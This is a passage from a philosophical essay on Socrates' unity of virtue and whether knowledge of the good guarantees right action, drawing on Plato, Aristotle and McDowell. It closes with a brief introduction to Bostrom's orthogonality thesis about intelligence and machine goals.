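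Other scholars have stopped looking for a single doctrine. Plato may have revised the view from one dialogue to the next, or Socrates may sometimes say things he doesn't believe because of the person he is talking to.

### Courage as knowledge that endures

Devereux thinks the *Protagoras* and the *Laches* are inconsistent. The *Protagoras* mostly favours the view that the virtues are identical, while in the *Laches* wisdom is the whole of virtue and the other virtues are its parts. On his reading, wisdom "contains" the others in the sense that whoever has wisdom has them too. Wisdom is also present in every virtuous act, whereas a brave act need not be just.

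On this reading, the refutation of Nicias shows that knowledge cannot distinguish courage from the other virtues, because every virtue requires the same knowledge of good and bad. Something other than knowledge must distinguish it, and Laches has already suggested endurance.

This seems to conflict with the end of the dialogue, where Socrates says that someone who knew all goods and evils would lack none of the virtues. If courage also takes endurance, a person could presumably have the knowledge and be too soft to act on it. Devereux had run into this problem himself. In 1977 he treated endurance as an independent quality of temperament, and Gould later pointed out that the end of the *Laches* leaves no room for one. He then accepted her suggestion that knowledge guarantees endurance:

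1. Courage is the knowledge of good and bad together with endurance.
2. Whoever has the knowledge of good and bad also has endurance.
3. So whoever has the knowledge of good and bad is brave.

Knowledge is therefore sufficient for courage, even though it is not the whole definition of courage. Similarly, lighting a fire is enough to produce both light and warmth, but a definition of "heater" has to include warmth and a definition of "lamp" has to include light.

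Premise 2 needs some defence. Devereux points out that Socrates often describes virtue as a struggle. Brave people fight against pain and desire (*Laches* 191d–e), and knowledge rules over anger and fear (*Protagoras* 352b–c). Someone who knows how to measure a pyramid still sees it as small from far away. Likewise, a soldier who knows that he should stay still feels afraid, but his knowledge is stronger than his fear. Endurance is what this strength looks like when there is something to resist. (Aristotle would call such a soldier self-controlled rather than virtuous, since he thinks that a virtuous person's feelings put up no serious fight.)

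If courage covers every struggle against appetite, however, little seems left for temperance. Devereux answers that in the *Charmides* and the *Protagoras* Socrates discusses only the intellectual side of *sōphrosynē*, such as prudence and an awareness of one's own limits. This gives temperance a role but makes it look very much like wisdom. Since wisdom is supposed to be the whole of virtue, temperance may no longer be just one part of it.

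To explain why the two dialogues differ, Devereux suggests that the historical Socrates had no systematic doctrine, and that Plato reproduced his unresolved claims in the *Protagoras* and then tidied them up in the *Laches*. Devereux calls this hypothesis speculative. Xenophon's reports are similarly mixed, which gives it some support. But it requires Plato to have written the *Laches* after the *Protagoras*, whereas Irwin treats the *Protagoras* as the dialogue in which Plato fills the gaps.

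### Premises taken from common opinion

Wolfsdorf explains the inconsistencies without supposing that Plato changed his mind. Each of the short dialogues starts from what an ordinary educated Athenian would believe, and Socrates can't question every such belief at once. When he needs a premise about a side topic, he often uses the conventional one. In the *Gorgias*, for example, he assumes that friendship depends on likeness to argue that befriending a tyrant corrupts the soul. In the *Lysis*, where friendship is the main topic, he argues against the same assumption.

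Wolfsdorf gives three signs that Plato is not recommending a statement Socrates makes: it is conventional, Socrates questions it elsewhere, and he does not repeat it in several dialogues. His example is the suggestion in the *Euthyphro* that piety is a part of justice. Socrates and Euthyphro are both at the courthouse because of legal cases involving impiety, and if justice is whatever the courts deal with, piety is naturally part of it. In the *Protagoras*, by contrast, the relation between the virtues is the main topic, and Socrates argues for an unconventional view of it.

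This works well for the *Euthyphro* but less well for the general claim that virtue has parts, because Socrates repeats that claim in the *Laches* and the *Meno*, and his refutation of Nicias in the *Laches* depends on it. Wolfsdorf can reply that a conclusion is only as firm as the premises behind it. Socrates' statement that he and Nicias have not discovered what courage is would then be provisional, and Nicias' definition might still be right.

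### Talk of parts as a test

Rudebusch, in *The Unity of Virtue, Ambiguity, and Socrates' Higher Purpose*, thinks Socrates deliberately introduces the parts of virtue, knowing that there are none. He starts from the *Apology*, where Socrates tells the jury that the oracle at Delphi had declared nobody wiser than him. Socrates concluded that human wisdom is worth very little, and that the god wanted him to examine people who thought they were wise and show them that they were not.

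One way to test an expert is to say something false and see whether the expert objects. Characters in Plato's *Protagoras* are aware of this tactic. When the sophist Prodicus says that "hard" means "bad" in Simonides' poem, Socrates suggests that he is joking and wants to see whether Protagoras can defend his own statement (341d). Socrates later suspects that Protagoras was testing him by saying that virtue has parts (349c–d).

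Rudebusch finds the same sequence in three dialogues. Meno says that it isn't hard to say what virtue is, Euthyphro boasts of his accurate knowledge of religious matters, and Laches agrees that he and Socrates know what virtue is. Socrates then tests each of them by suggesting that virtue, or justice, has parts, and each agrees. In the *Laches*, Nicias agrees too, although his own definition makes courage the whole of virtue. If he had known what courage was, he could have passed the test by denying that it was only a part.

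Rudebusch's best argument is that we should apply the same standard to each of Socrates' claims. Hardly anyone takes Socrates at face value when he says that he and Laches know what virtue is, since he denies having such expertise elsewhere in the same dialogue (186b–c, 200e). But he says this more firmly than he says that virtue has parts, so on Rudebusch's argument we shouldn't take the statement about parts at face value either.

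However, the scene with Prodicus is a poor model for Nicias's case. Socrates had prompted Prodicus to give the false explanation and dropped it as soon as Protagoras objected, so the "test" may have been a face-saving excuse. Socrates also explained the test on the spot, pointing to the next line of the poem as proof, whereas he explains nothing to Nicias. Nicias leaves believing that his definition was wrong, when on Rudebusch's reading it was right and the mistake was the one Socrates had encouraged. Nicias may be more aware that he is ignorant, but he is mistaken about what he got wrong.

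The method can also easily be used to support the opposite view. Protagoras charges money for his wisdom, so he is an obvious person to test, and a reader who thinks Socrates believes virtue has parts could say that his arguments for unity were the test. Rudebusch can answer that Socrates argues at length for the unity of virtue but only suggests that it has parts. That difference matters, but less than it might, because some of the arguments are so bad.

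### Arguments aimed at Protagoras

Readers who pay most attention to the drama start from the bad arguments. McCoy, in *Protagoras on Human Nature, Wisdom, and the Good*, lists Weiss, Dyson and Hemmenway among those who think that Socrates brings up hedonism to reveal what Protagoras believes. One can read the arguments about the virtues in the same way, as an attempt to show the company, including young Hippocrates, that Protagoras doesn't understand the virtue he sells. For this purpose an argument needn't be valid, as long as Protagoras can't say what is wrong with it. *Socrates Philosophist* describes some of the fallacies as too obvious to be accidental and suggests that Socrates may be "fighting sophistry with sophistry".

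The setting supports the idea that Plato wanted to embarrass Protagoras. Protagoras promises to teach good household management while staying with Callias, who, as Wolfsdorf notes, later ruined one of the richest families in Athens. Many of the other guests became notorious, and several suffered death, exile or the loss of their property. None of the others at Callias' house is with Socrates in the *Phaedo* on the day he dies.

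Shaw adds that the sophists in Plato's dialogues have absorbed popular morality but are ashamed to state it openly. This fits Protagoras' embarrassment when Socrates asks whether people can be temperate in acting unjustly.

But the drama does not flatter Socrates either. The dialogue opens with a friend teasing him about Alcibiades, the brilliant young man who later betrayed Athens. Arieti, in *Interpreting Plato*, thinks Plato's audience would have remembered Alcibiades as Socrates' great failure as a teacher. *Virtue, Knowledge and Human Excellence*, a 1980 dissertation, goes further and suggests that Plato may be portraying Socrates as arguing ineffectively because he does not see that refuting people cannot make them good.

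These readings explain why Plato might have left bad arguments in the dialogue, but they don't show that Socrates disbelieves the conclusions. A barrister can trap a witness with an unfair question and still believe the witness is guilty. Protagoras also corrects Socrates at least once, when he points out that he never said all confident people are brave, so if that argument was meant to expose him, it failed. In other dialogues, Socrates argues that virtue depends on wisdom when his partners are not professional sophists, and Nicias has heard him say something similar many times.

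### How the two men change places

At the end of the *Protagoras*, Socrates imagines the outcome of the discussion as a person who laughs at him and Protagoras: "What strange creatures you are" (361a, in Lamb's translation). Socrates, who doubted that virtue can be taught, has argued that it is knowledge, "which is the best way to make virtue appear teachable" (361b). Protagoras, who teaches virtue for a fee, now seems eager to show that it is almost anything but knowledge.

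Socrates' side of the reversal comes from three claims that cannot all be true:

- Virtue cannot be taught.
- Virtue is knowledge.
- Knowledge can be taught.

Socrates starts from the first claim and ends by supporting the other two. Wolfsdorf takes this as a genuine change of mind, because Socrates' opening doubt rested on what the Athenians believe and he has since found a better reason for the opposite view.

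Socrates may not reach a definite view in the *Protagoras*, since he calls the result an extraordinary tangle (361c). In the *Meno* he reasons in the other direction, from the lack of teachers to doubt that virtue is knowledge.

Protagoras' reversal is less embarrassing than Socrates makes it sound. It is a contradiction only if knowledge is the only thing that can be taught. A wrestling coach makes pupils stronger as well as more skilful, and Protagoras could say that a good upbringing does the same for the soul.

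The passage counts against the idea that Socrates only wanted to humiliate a sophist. Just before it, he says that his only reason for asking these questions was to examine virtue (360e), and he asks Protagoras to go on examining it with him. Someone trying to trick Protagoras might say this too, but Socrates had already refuted him by then. The passage is much weaker evidence about what kind of unity Socrates has in mind, because he does not say whether the virtues are all the same knowledge.

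### The readings and the passages that divide them

Socrates comes closest to stating the choice when he repeats his opening question at 349b–c. But his two alternatives, one thing with five names or separate things unlike one another, leave out the view that the virtues are separate but very similar, like pieces of gold. Socrates does mention the gold again immediately afterwards, when he reminds Protagoras of his earlier answer. So even if he rejects the view that the virtues are separate and unlike, it doesn't follow that he thinks they are identical.

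The table compares the main readings on this and the other disputed passages. "Common core" covers Woodruff's version and that of Brickhouse and Smith.

| Passage | Identity | Inseparability | Common core | Devereux | Rudebusch | Dramatic readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Protagoras* 329c–d, 349b–c: one thing with several names? | Fits | "One thing" must change its meaning | "One thing" must mean one essence or power | Favours identity | Fits | Prepares the attack on Protagoras |
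| 331a–b: justice and piety are the same or extremely alike | Hedge is awkward | Hedge is awkward | Fits | Leaves identity open | Hedge is awkward | Protagoras misses a false choice |
| 333b: temperance and wisdom are one, justice and piety almost the same | "One" fits, "almost" is awkward | "One" must mean inseparable | Fits if "one" means one essence | Favours identity | "One" fits, "almost" is awkward | Protagoras misses an ambiguity |
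| 360d: courage is wisdom about what to fear | Must be another description of the knowledge of good and bad | Fits | Fits, as one use of the knowledge | Counts against identity | Same as for identity | Protagoras has to give in |
| *Laches* 199e: courage would be the whole of virtue | Courage is not a part after all | Courage must be narrower than the knowledge it requires | Nicias gives up too soon | Fits | Talk of parts was a test | Needs a separate explanation |
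| *Meno* 78d–79e: justice is a part of virtue | Must be Meno's view or the popular one | Fits | Fits | Fits | Talk of parts was a test | Needs a separate explanation |

Vlastos's reading is hardest to reconcile with the *Protagoras*, which is awkward because Socrates asks the question most directly there, while Penner's has most of its difficulties in the other dialogues. Rudebusch has to explain away the same passages as Penner, but he can use one explanation for all of them, whereas Penner needs a separate one for the *Laches*. The common-core readings fit all the dialogues fairly well, partly because their defenders interpret "one" and "part" rather loosely. They still have to explain why Socrates treats it as a contradiction that courage should be both a part of virtue and the whole of it.

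The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Socrates may never be satisfied with a definition of a single virtue because the virtues cannot be told apart. But people also fail to define things that are distinct, and Socrates' questioning makes failure more likely.

Devereux takes each dialogue to mean what it seems to mean, so he has the least to explain away. But his reading depends on an account of Plato's development that nobody can currently check. It would help to know the order in which Plato wrote the dialogues, and if the *Laches* turned out to be the earlier dialogue, Devereux's account would have to be abandoned. Studies of Plato's style have helped scholars sort the dialogues into early, middle and late groups, but they have not produced an agreed order within the early group.

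The discovery of a lost text could also help. Other followers of Socrates wrote dialogues about him, including Antisthenes, who was perhaps twenty years older than Plato and whose many works are almost entirely lost. If Antisthenes' Socrates also spoke of the virtues both as one thing and as parts, that would make it more likely that the real Socrates did, but it would not settle what Plato's character means at 349b.

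We could test Rudebusch's reading against Plato's text. If talk of parts is a way of examining people who claim to be wise, Socrates should have no reason to use it with a friend who makes no such claim. The short dialogues contain no clear case of his doing so. In the *Republic*, he does define courage, temperance and justice separately for Glaucon and Adeimantus, who don't pretend to be experts, but by then he also divides the soul into parts, and most scholars think he is expressing Plato's later views.

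## Whether knowing the good guarantees doing it

Scholars disagree about how the virtues are one, but nearly all think Socrates ties virtue very closely to knowledge of good and bad. If virtue simply is this knowledge, anyone who knows enough is a good person. Most people find that harder to believe than the claim that courage and justice go together, because they have met intelligent, well-informed people who behave badly.

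### From learning justice to being just

In Plato's *Gorgias* (460a–c), Socrates argues that people who have learned what is just never wish to do wrong. Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, has said that nobody should blame a teacher when a pupil misuses rhetoric, any more than a boxing trainer when a boxer fights unfairly. But he also says that his pupils will learn from him what is just, if they don't know it already. Socrates replies that learning building makes someone a builder and learning medicine makes someone a doctor, so learning what is just makes someone just. He adds that just people wish to act justly. It follows that Gorgias' pupils will never wish to do wrong, so there will be no misuse of rhetoric for Gorgias to excuse.

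The comparison between virtue and craft is weak on the central question of whether knowing the good guarantees doing it. We call people builders because they are able to build, and a builder who refuses to work on your house is still a builder. But someone who is able to act justly and refuses is not just. Justice therefore requires wanting to act justly, as well as the kind of ability that lessons in a craft supply.

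Elsewhere, Socrates says that everyone already has the desire they need. Plato never sets out the whole argument in one place, but one can assemble it from several dialogues:

1. The knowledge that makes people virtuous is knowledge of good and bad.
2. Everyone wants what is really good for them.
3. Acting justly is always better for the agent than acting unjustly.
4. No passion or appetite can make people act against this knowledge.
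5. So whoever has this knowledge acts justly.

Suppose that an orphan's guardian could steal the child's inheritance without anyone finding out. By premise 3, stealing the money would be worse for the guardian than leaving it alone. If she has the knowledge in premise 1, she knows this. By premise 2 she wants what is better for her, and by premise 4 neither greed nor fear of poverty will stop her from acting on what she knows. So she leaves the money alone.

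Sheffield (2025) describes a shorter version, which mentions only the desire for one's own good and the knowledge of what it is. The other premises are easy to overlook, but the argument fails without them. Each premise excludes a different kind of person:

| If this premise is false | This person is possible |
|---|---|
| The knowledge is of good and bad | A virtuoso of some other subject, whose learning counts as virtue although he has no idea what is worth wanting |
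| Everyone wants what is really good for them | Someone who knows what would be good for him and wants something else |
| Acting justly is better for the agent | A wise person who cheats whenever cheating pays |
| No passion overrides this knowledge | Someone who knows better and gives in to temptation |

### Whether anyone wants what is bad

The main argument for premise 2 is in Plato's *Meno* (77b–78b). Meno has defined virtue as desiring fine things and being able to get them. Socrates asks whether some people desire bad things instead. Meno says that they do, and that some of them mistake the bad things for good ones while others know perfectly well that they are bad. Socrates argues that nobody belongs to the latter group:

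1. People who desire bad things because they think them good are really desiring the good.
2. People who desire bad things and know that they are bad know that these things will harm them.
3. Harm makes people miserable, and miserable people are unhappy.
4. Nobody wants to be miserable and unhappy.
5. So nobody desires bad things knowing that they are bad.

Socrates concludes that the desire for good things is part of human nature, and "in this respect one man is no better than another" (*Meno* 78b, in Lamb's translation). If people don't differ in what they ultimately want, they must differ in their ability to get it, and knowledge is an obvious candidate for that ability.

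Step 1 is reasonable, but it needs some care. A walker who picks a death cap by mistake wants to eat *that* mushroom, which is poisonous, so in one sense he wants something bad. Socrates means that the walker isn't trying to eat poison.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is more doubtful. A man may want to ring his former wife at midnight, know that the call will make him miserable, and not want to be miserable. He has two desires that he can't satisfy together. Socrates can say that people will always act on the desire to avoid misery, but then he needs premise 4 as well. Some people who feel very guilty also seem to want to suffer, although Socrates could reply that they expect the suffering to do them good.

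The argument also concerns only harm to the person who has the desire. A burglar knows that burglary is bad for the householder, and nothing in the *Meno* passage implies that this should bother him.

Plato's Socrates makes a stronger claim to Polus, a younger orator who envies tyrants because they can kill, rob and banish anyone they like. Socrates says that tyrants do what they think fit but not what they wish. People who take unpleasant medicine wish for health, not for the medicine, and merchants who go to sea wish for wealth, not for the danger of the voyage (467c–d). In general, people wish for the good they are acting for, not for the act itself. A tyrant kills his rivals because he thinks it will benefit him. If it makes his life worse, he has done what he thought fit without doing what he wished (468d).

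We sometimes say that a person got what he chose but not what he wanted, as when a collector pays a fortune for a forged Vermeer. It sounds odd to say that a tyrant who wanted his rival dead and had him killed did not do what he wished, but this is the same way of talking.

In a dissertation on desire in the *Gorgias* and *Republic*, Chafets follows Rachel Barney in separating two claims. The Reality Thesis is that all desire is for what is really good, even if we never find out what that is. The Appearance Thesis connects desire with what *appears* good. Socrates' verdict on the tyrant depends on the Reality Thesis, since the tyrant got everything that appeared good to him. The argument about the guardian requires only that people pursue what they think is good for them, because the real good and the apparent good are the same for someone who knows what is good.

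This helps Socrates, because the Reality Thesis is very controversial. Penner and Christopher Rowe defend a bold version, on which people desire only what is really good, and mistaken actions result only from false beliefs about how to get it. Wolfsdorf, in a review of Naomi Reshotko's *Socratic Virtue*, says that Penner "grossly misinterprets" the *Gorgias*'s claim about desire, and also rejects the attempt to extend this account to the *Meno*.

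### Whether justice is good for the just

Polus thinks that plenty of wrongdoers are happy. His example is Archelaus, the ruler of Macedonia, who got his uncle and cousin drunk and murdered them. Archelaus then threw his seven-year-old brother down a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose (471a–c). Socrates says that an unjust man is wretched whether or not anyone catches him, and that he himself would rather suffer wrong than do it. He argues as follows (474c–475c):

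1. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it (Polus admits this).
2. If one thing is more shameful than another, it must be more painful, or worse, or both.
3. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.
4. So doing wrong is worse than suffering it.

Step 2 does not specify for whom the shameful thing is painful or bad. Socrates reaches it by generalizing from beautiful things, and he says that beautiful bodies please the people who look at them (474d). By the same reasoning, what Archelaus did could be shameful because it was bad for his family and for Macedonia. Polus doesn't notice that Archelaus could then be a disgrace and still be happy.

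The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Socrates compares injustice to disease in the *Crito*. He argues that life is not worth living with a ruined body, and still less when wrongdoing has damaged the more important part of us. This is a better reason than the one he gives Polus, but it is only a comparison. Archelaus seems to have felt fine, whereas sick people usually notice that something is wrong.

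The strength of premise 3 depends on how virtue is related to happiness. In *Happiness and Virtue in Socrates' Moral Theory*, Vlastos distinguishes three views: virtue is only a means to happiness, a part of it, or the whole of it. If virtue is only a means, justice will usually benefit the just person, but the guardian who is certain not to be caught looks like an exception. If virtue is one part of happiness among others, a large enough fortune might outweigh it. If virtue is the whole of happiness, injustice can never benefit the unjust person, but then a just man is happy even under torture.

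Socrates could also say that justice is the part of happiness that always outweighs the rest. Alfonso Gómez-Lobo attributes roughly this view to him in a review of Brickhouse and Smith's *Socratic Moral Psychology*. Brickhouse and Smith think a tyrant would stop if he understood both that his acts were wrong and that wrongdoing damages the wrongdoer. Gómez-Lobo objects that tyrants already understand that their acts are wrong. Thrasymachus, who admires tyranny, calls it the most perfect injustice (*Republic* 344a). Gómez-Lobo thinks a tyrant's only mistake is believing that injustice is good for him. He also rejects Brickhouse and Smith's suggestion that the harm lies in things like being hated and having to guard against attack. In his view, even a tyrant who is never in danger has harmed himself by depriving himself of justice.

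If Gómez-Lobo is right about what tyrants know, Socrates argued too hastily against Gorgias. People can know which acts are just without being just. To be just, they also need to know that justice is good for them, so premise 1 has to mention knowledge of good and bad, not merely knowledge of what is just.

### What appetites do

In the *Protagoras*, Socrates supports premise 4 by explaining weakness of will as a mistake in measuring pleasures and pains. But he also mentions anger, fear and sexual desire fairly often, and scholars disagree about what he thinks they do.

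For Penner, Rowe and Reshotko, every action comes from the desire for the good together with beliefs about how to get it. Appetites contribute information, as when a hiker learns from her thirst that she needs water. Brickhouse and Smith reply that some appetites aim only at pleasure, and that they make whatever they aim at seem beneficial. Someone who keeps giving in to them gets used to accepting these appearances uncritically and becomes worse at judging what is good for him. Brickhouse and Smith think this explains how wrongdoing damages the soul and how punishment can help repair it.

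The two sides may be closer than they seem. Shaw, who also reviewed the book, points out that Reshotko says urges and drives "influence our rational assessment of different courses of action" and denies only that they cause behaviour without first affecting our beliefs.

Shaw prefers a proposal by Rachel Singpurwalla, who thinks that passions such as fear and anger *are* beliefs about what is good or bad, based on how things appear. This fits the *Protagoras*, where Socrates defines fear as an expectation of something bad, since an expectation is a kind of belief. Socrates also says there that brave people have noble fears and cowards have base ones (360a–b), which suggests that their fears differ in more than strength. On Singpurwalla's view, fear can directly make a soldier run, whereas Brickhouse and Smith think it must first lead him to believe that running is best.

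A clear case of someone acting against what he believes at that moment would be a problem for all of these accounts. Plato describes one in the *Republic* (439e–440a), where Leontius is disgusted with himself for wanting to look at some corpses but finally runs up and stares at them. Gómez-Lobo finds no such case in the earlier dialogues. He notes that Brickhouse and Smith concede that their account leaves no room for one, and he concludes that they are intellectualists after all.

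Their disagreement with Penner still matters in practice. If appetites can corrupt people's judgement, a pupil may need disciplined appetites before lessons about the good will have any lasting effect. So even if everyone who knows the good does it, the best teacher might still be unable to get some people to know it.

### Whether people could misuse the knowledge

A doctor who knows which dose of a drug cures also knows which dose kills. If virtue is knowledge, it seems a virtuous person should be unusually good at doing wrong.

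Socrates argues for almost exactly this in Plato's *Hippias Minor*. When the sophist Hippias says that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar, Socrates asks who would be best at lying about three times seven hundred. The best liar must be able to work out the answer, because an ignorant one might say 2,100 by accident (366c–367a). So in arithmetic the best liar and the best truth-teller are the same person.

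Socrates then collects cases in which failing on purpose is better than failing unwillingly. A good runner can choose to run slowly, and a good singer can choose to sing out of tune. A doctor who harms patients on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake (375b). Finally, he applies the pattern to justice (375d–376b):

1. Justice is a power, or knowledge, or both.
2. So the more powerful and wiser soul is more just.
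3. That soul is also better able to do both good and shameful things.
4. So when the better soul does wrong, it does so willingly, whereas the worse soul does so unwillingly.
5. A good man is a man with a good soul.
6. So the man who does wrong willingly, "if there be such a man", is the good man (376b, in Fowler's translation).

Hippias says he can't agree. Socrates answers that he can't agree with himself either, but that the conclusion seems to follow from what they have said.

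The "if" matters because "Any grandmaster who loses to a beginner does so on purpose" can be true even if no grandmaster ever loses to a beginner. According to *The Sage and the Sophist*, O'Brien takes the clause as an allusion to Socrates' view that nobody does wrong willingly. Stefou, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, also thinks the dialogue is consistent with what Socrates says elsewhere, since the just man refuses to do injustice because he does not want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the awkward conclusion depends on premises Hippias supports, including that people can go wrong willingly.

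Aristotle found the argument in the *Hippias Minor* misleading. One of Socrates' examples is that feet that limp willingly are better than feet that can't help limping (374c–d). In the *Metaphysics* (1025a), Aristotle answers that a man who limps on purpose is only imitating a lame man. Someone who actually made himself lame on purpose would be worse than someone lame against his will, and so would someone who did wrong on purpose be worse than someone who did it unwillingly.

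The four premises suggest a further reply. A doctor who poisons his rich uncle wants the inheritance, and his medical knowledge doesn't cover whether the inheritance is worth having. People can misuse a craft because their goals come from outside it. The knowledge of good and bad, however, is about which goals are worth having. If everyone wants what is really good for them, nobody has a further goal that would lead them to use this knowledge to make their own lives worse.

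However, they might use it to make *other people's* lives worse. A torturer who understood what ruins a human life would be very good at torture. Only premise 3 excludes him, because it implies that his cruelty is bad for him too. Socrates' answer to the problem of misuse therefore relies heavily on that premise, for which he gives Polus a poor argument.

Plato returned to clever villains in the *Republic*. Socrates says there that educators can't put knowledge into a soul as if putting sight into blind eyes. The soul can already see, but someone has to turn it in the right direction (518b–d). The other so-called virtues come from habit and practice, but the power of thought never goes away, and it becomes useful or harmful depending on which way it faces. People called bad but clever see sharply whatever interests them, and the sharper their sight, the more harm they do. If someone had freed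 them in childhood from the pull of food and similar pleasures, they would have seen higher things just as sharply (518d–519b).

These villains are not a counterexample to the four-premise argument, because they don't know what is good. But the passage does show that greater intelligence doesn't automatically lead to knowledge of the good, since a villain can use it to become more effective at doing wrong.

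### Aristotle's objections

Aristotle agrees with Socrates that virtue requires practical wisdom, but thinks Socrates left out character. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he asks why anyone needs practical wisdom at all, if knowing what is just doesn't make people more able to act justly (1143b). He compares this to medicine, since knowing it doesn't make people more able to do what healthy people do. He thinks people become just mainly by doing just things from childhood on. Knowledge then improves the character they already have. A child may be naturally bold, but boldness without reason is like a strong body that can't see, which falls harder when it stumbles (1144b).

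Aristotle also thinks that people can do everything a just person would do and still not be just. They may obey the law unwillingly, out of ignorance, or for some ulterior reason, whereas a good person chooses just acts for their own sake (1144a). A guardian seems to fail this test if she leaves an orphan's money alone because stealing it would be bad for her. Socrates can reply that she does choose justice for its own sake, but only if justice is part or all of her good rather than just a means to happiness.

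Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to hit whatever target one has chosen. A surgeon planning an operation and a burglar planning a break-in both have it. We praise cleverness if the target is noble, but if the target is bad, it is "mere smartness" (1144a, in W. D. Ross's translation). Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right target. Aristotle thinks that only good people can see what the right target is, because wickedness makes us mistaken about the starting points of action. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

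Aristotle's view is surprisingly close to that of Socrates. Both hold that everyone who has the relevant kind of wisdom is good, but they explain it differently. Aristotle thinks a person must already be good to gain practical wisdom, much as a pilot must already have good eyesight to get a licence. On his view, then, a bad person could not be made good by being given practical wisdom.

Aristotle's remaining objection concerns weakness of will. He reports Socrates' view that nobody acts against what they judge best except through ignorance, and says it plainly conflicts with what we observe (1145b). But he concedes a lot to Socrates in his own explanation. Suppose a man knows that he should never drink more than two cups of wine, and that the cup in front of him is his third. According to Aristotle, a strong desire can leave his knowledge of the general rule intact but affect his grasp of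 the particular fact. Either he loses it, or he has it only in the way a drunk man has the verses of the philosopher Empedocles when he recites them (1147b). Aristotle admits that Socrates' position "seems to result", because the passion does not overpower knowledge in the strict sense.

Premise 4 then holds only if the knowledge includes a clear awareness of the cup in hand. Someone could understand every general truth about how to live and still pour the third cup. If he loses that awareness, more argument may not bring it back. Aristotle says that the weak-willed man regains his knowledge the way a drunk or sleeping person does, and that we should ask natural scientists how that happens.

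### McDowell's reply

Drawing heavily on Aristotle, John McDowell defends the identification of virtue with knowledge in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He treats the virtuous person's sensitivity to what a situation requires as something like perception. His main example is kindness, which can't just be a tendency to spare people's feelings, because other people's rights sometimes matter more. A teacher who raises a tearful student's mark is being unfair to the rest of the class. A truly kind teacher would see this, so kindness requires the sensitivity that makes people fair. Since the concerns of any virtue can arise in the same situation as those of any other, McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the rest. On his view, the names of the virtues mark different ways a single sensitivity shows itself, much as Ariston compared virtue to one knife that cuts different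 things.

McDowell denies that two people could see a situation in exactly the same way and only one of them act well. If they could, virtue would be more than a sensitivity to what a situation requires. In his view, someone who fails to act well may see roughly what the virtuous person sees, but a desire to do something else clouds their appreciation of it.

To explain the difference, McDowell says that virtue *silences* some considerations. For example, two soldiers might both stay to hold a bridge. One weighs the danger against his duty, decides that duty is more important, and overcomes his urge to run. Aristotle would call him self-controlled. The other soldier is brave. He values his life too, but in this situation the danger doesn't strike him as any reason to leave. The two act alike but see the situation differently, and a soldier who runs away doesn't fully share the brave man's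 view either. On this account, desires can prevent people from having the brave man's knowledge, but they never defeat it in someone who has it.

*Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* discusses philosophers who find silencing an implausible picture of virtue, and who think that a virtuous person differs from a self-controlled one simply in not feeling torn. The paper argues that this compromise doesn't work, because if virtue can have real costs and a virtuous person can be right to feel bad about them, there is no principled reason why a virtuous person couldn't also feel torn. For McDowell, the dispute affects more than the definition of self-control, because if the brave soldier still counts the danger as a reason to leave, the self-controlled soldier may see exactly what he sees, and the difference between them need not be one of knowledge.

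Other critics say that perception can't move anyone to act without a desire. Suppose two people about to leave for a party both know that a friend is in trouble and would welcome company. One goes to the party and the other goes to the friend. The critics would say that they know the same fact but want different things. McDowell replies that for the one who skips the party, the friend's trouble stands out as *the* fact that matters, and that we can't divide this into a plain fact and a separate desire. Concern for friends doesn't explain enough, since a person could help a friend out of concern while thinking it the wrong thing to do. We would also have to mention the person's whole conception of how to live, which we can understand only by seeing how they respond to particular cases. This is a good reason to think that we can't *describe* the desire separately, but it is less clear that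 it shows nobody could have the perception without the desire.

McDowell's defence also makes the knowledge much harder to acquire. He thinks no set of rules could capture it, because anyone who applied the rules mechanically would eventually reach a result that seemed wrong. So teachers can only give a few examples and discuss them. Pupils can handle new cases because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers. McDowell takes this idea from Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to add 2. The pupil gets everything right up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and thinks he is still doing the same thing. No finite number of examples rules out such a misunderstanding.

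A person who lacked the shared responses might therefore gain nothing from lessons in virtue. McDowell also denies that there is any neutral standpoint from which one could prove to such a person that virtue is rational. He still thinks argument can be useful, since a skilful description can sometimes bring people to see a situation differently. But he says he has hardly discussed how people acquire virtue.

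One can then easily maintain that whoever knows enough is good, but ordinary learning may never amount to knowing enough. Someone could read and remember every book on ethics without acquiring the right sensitivity. People who do acquire it mostly learn it the way children pick up Greek, as Protagoras said in his long speech.

A concession in one of McDowell's notes causes him further trouble. He allows that people can appreciate what a way of thinking is like from the inside without actually thinking that way, provided it is close enough to their own. A good confidence trickster may be able to do this with kindness. He can tell what a kind person would notice, feel and do next, and he uses all of it to rob them. If he can answer every question about kindness as well as a kind person can, it is natural to say that he knows what kindness requires. McDowell has to say that the trickster does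 not fully know it. He can point out that the trickster sees his victim's savings as a reason to lie and the kind person does not, but that looks at least as much like a difference in what they want as a difference in what they know.

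## The orthogonality thesis and whether intelligent machines must be good

McDowell's confidence trickster understands kindness well enough to exploit it. Philosophers of artificial intelligence have asked whether a machine could resemble him but be far more intelligent than any human being, with bad or pointless goals. If knowledge makes people good, as Socrates thought, one might hope that a machine would also become good once it was intelligent enough. The best-known reason for doubting this is the orthogonality thesis. It is named after the axes of a graph, which are at right angles ("orthogonal"), so a point can have any position along one axis whatever its position along the other.

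### What the thesis says

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In principle, an agent of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island, to calculate the digits of pi forever, or, in what has become the standard example, to make as many paperclips as possible.

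Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. He says "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a very intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

The thesis is easy to defend for anyone who agrees with David Hume that beliefs alone never move people to act. On Hume's view, a machine could learn everything there is to know about right and wrong without acquiring a new desire. But many philosophers reject Hume's view, including McDowell. Bostrom therefore describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

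1. The agent has the motivating beliefs, but also has a standing desire strong enough to override them.
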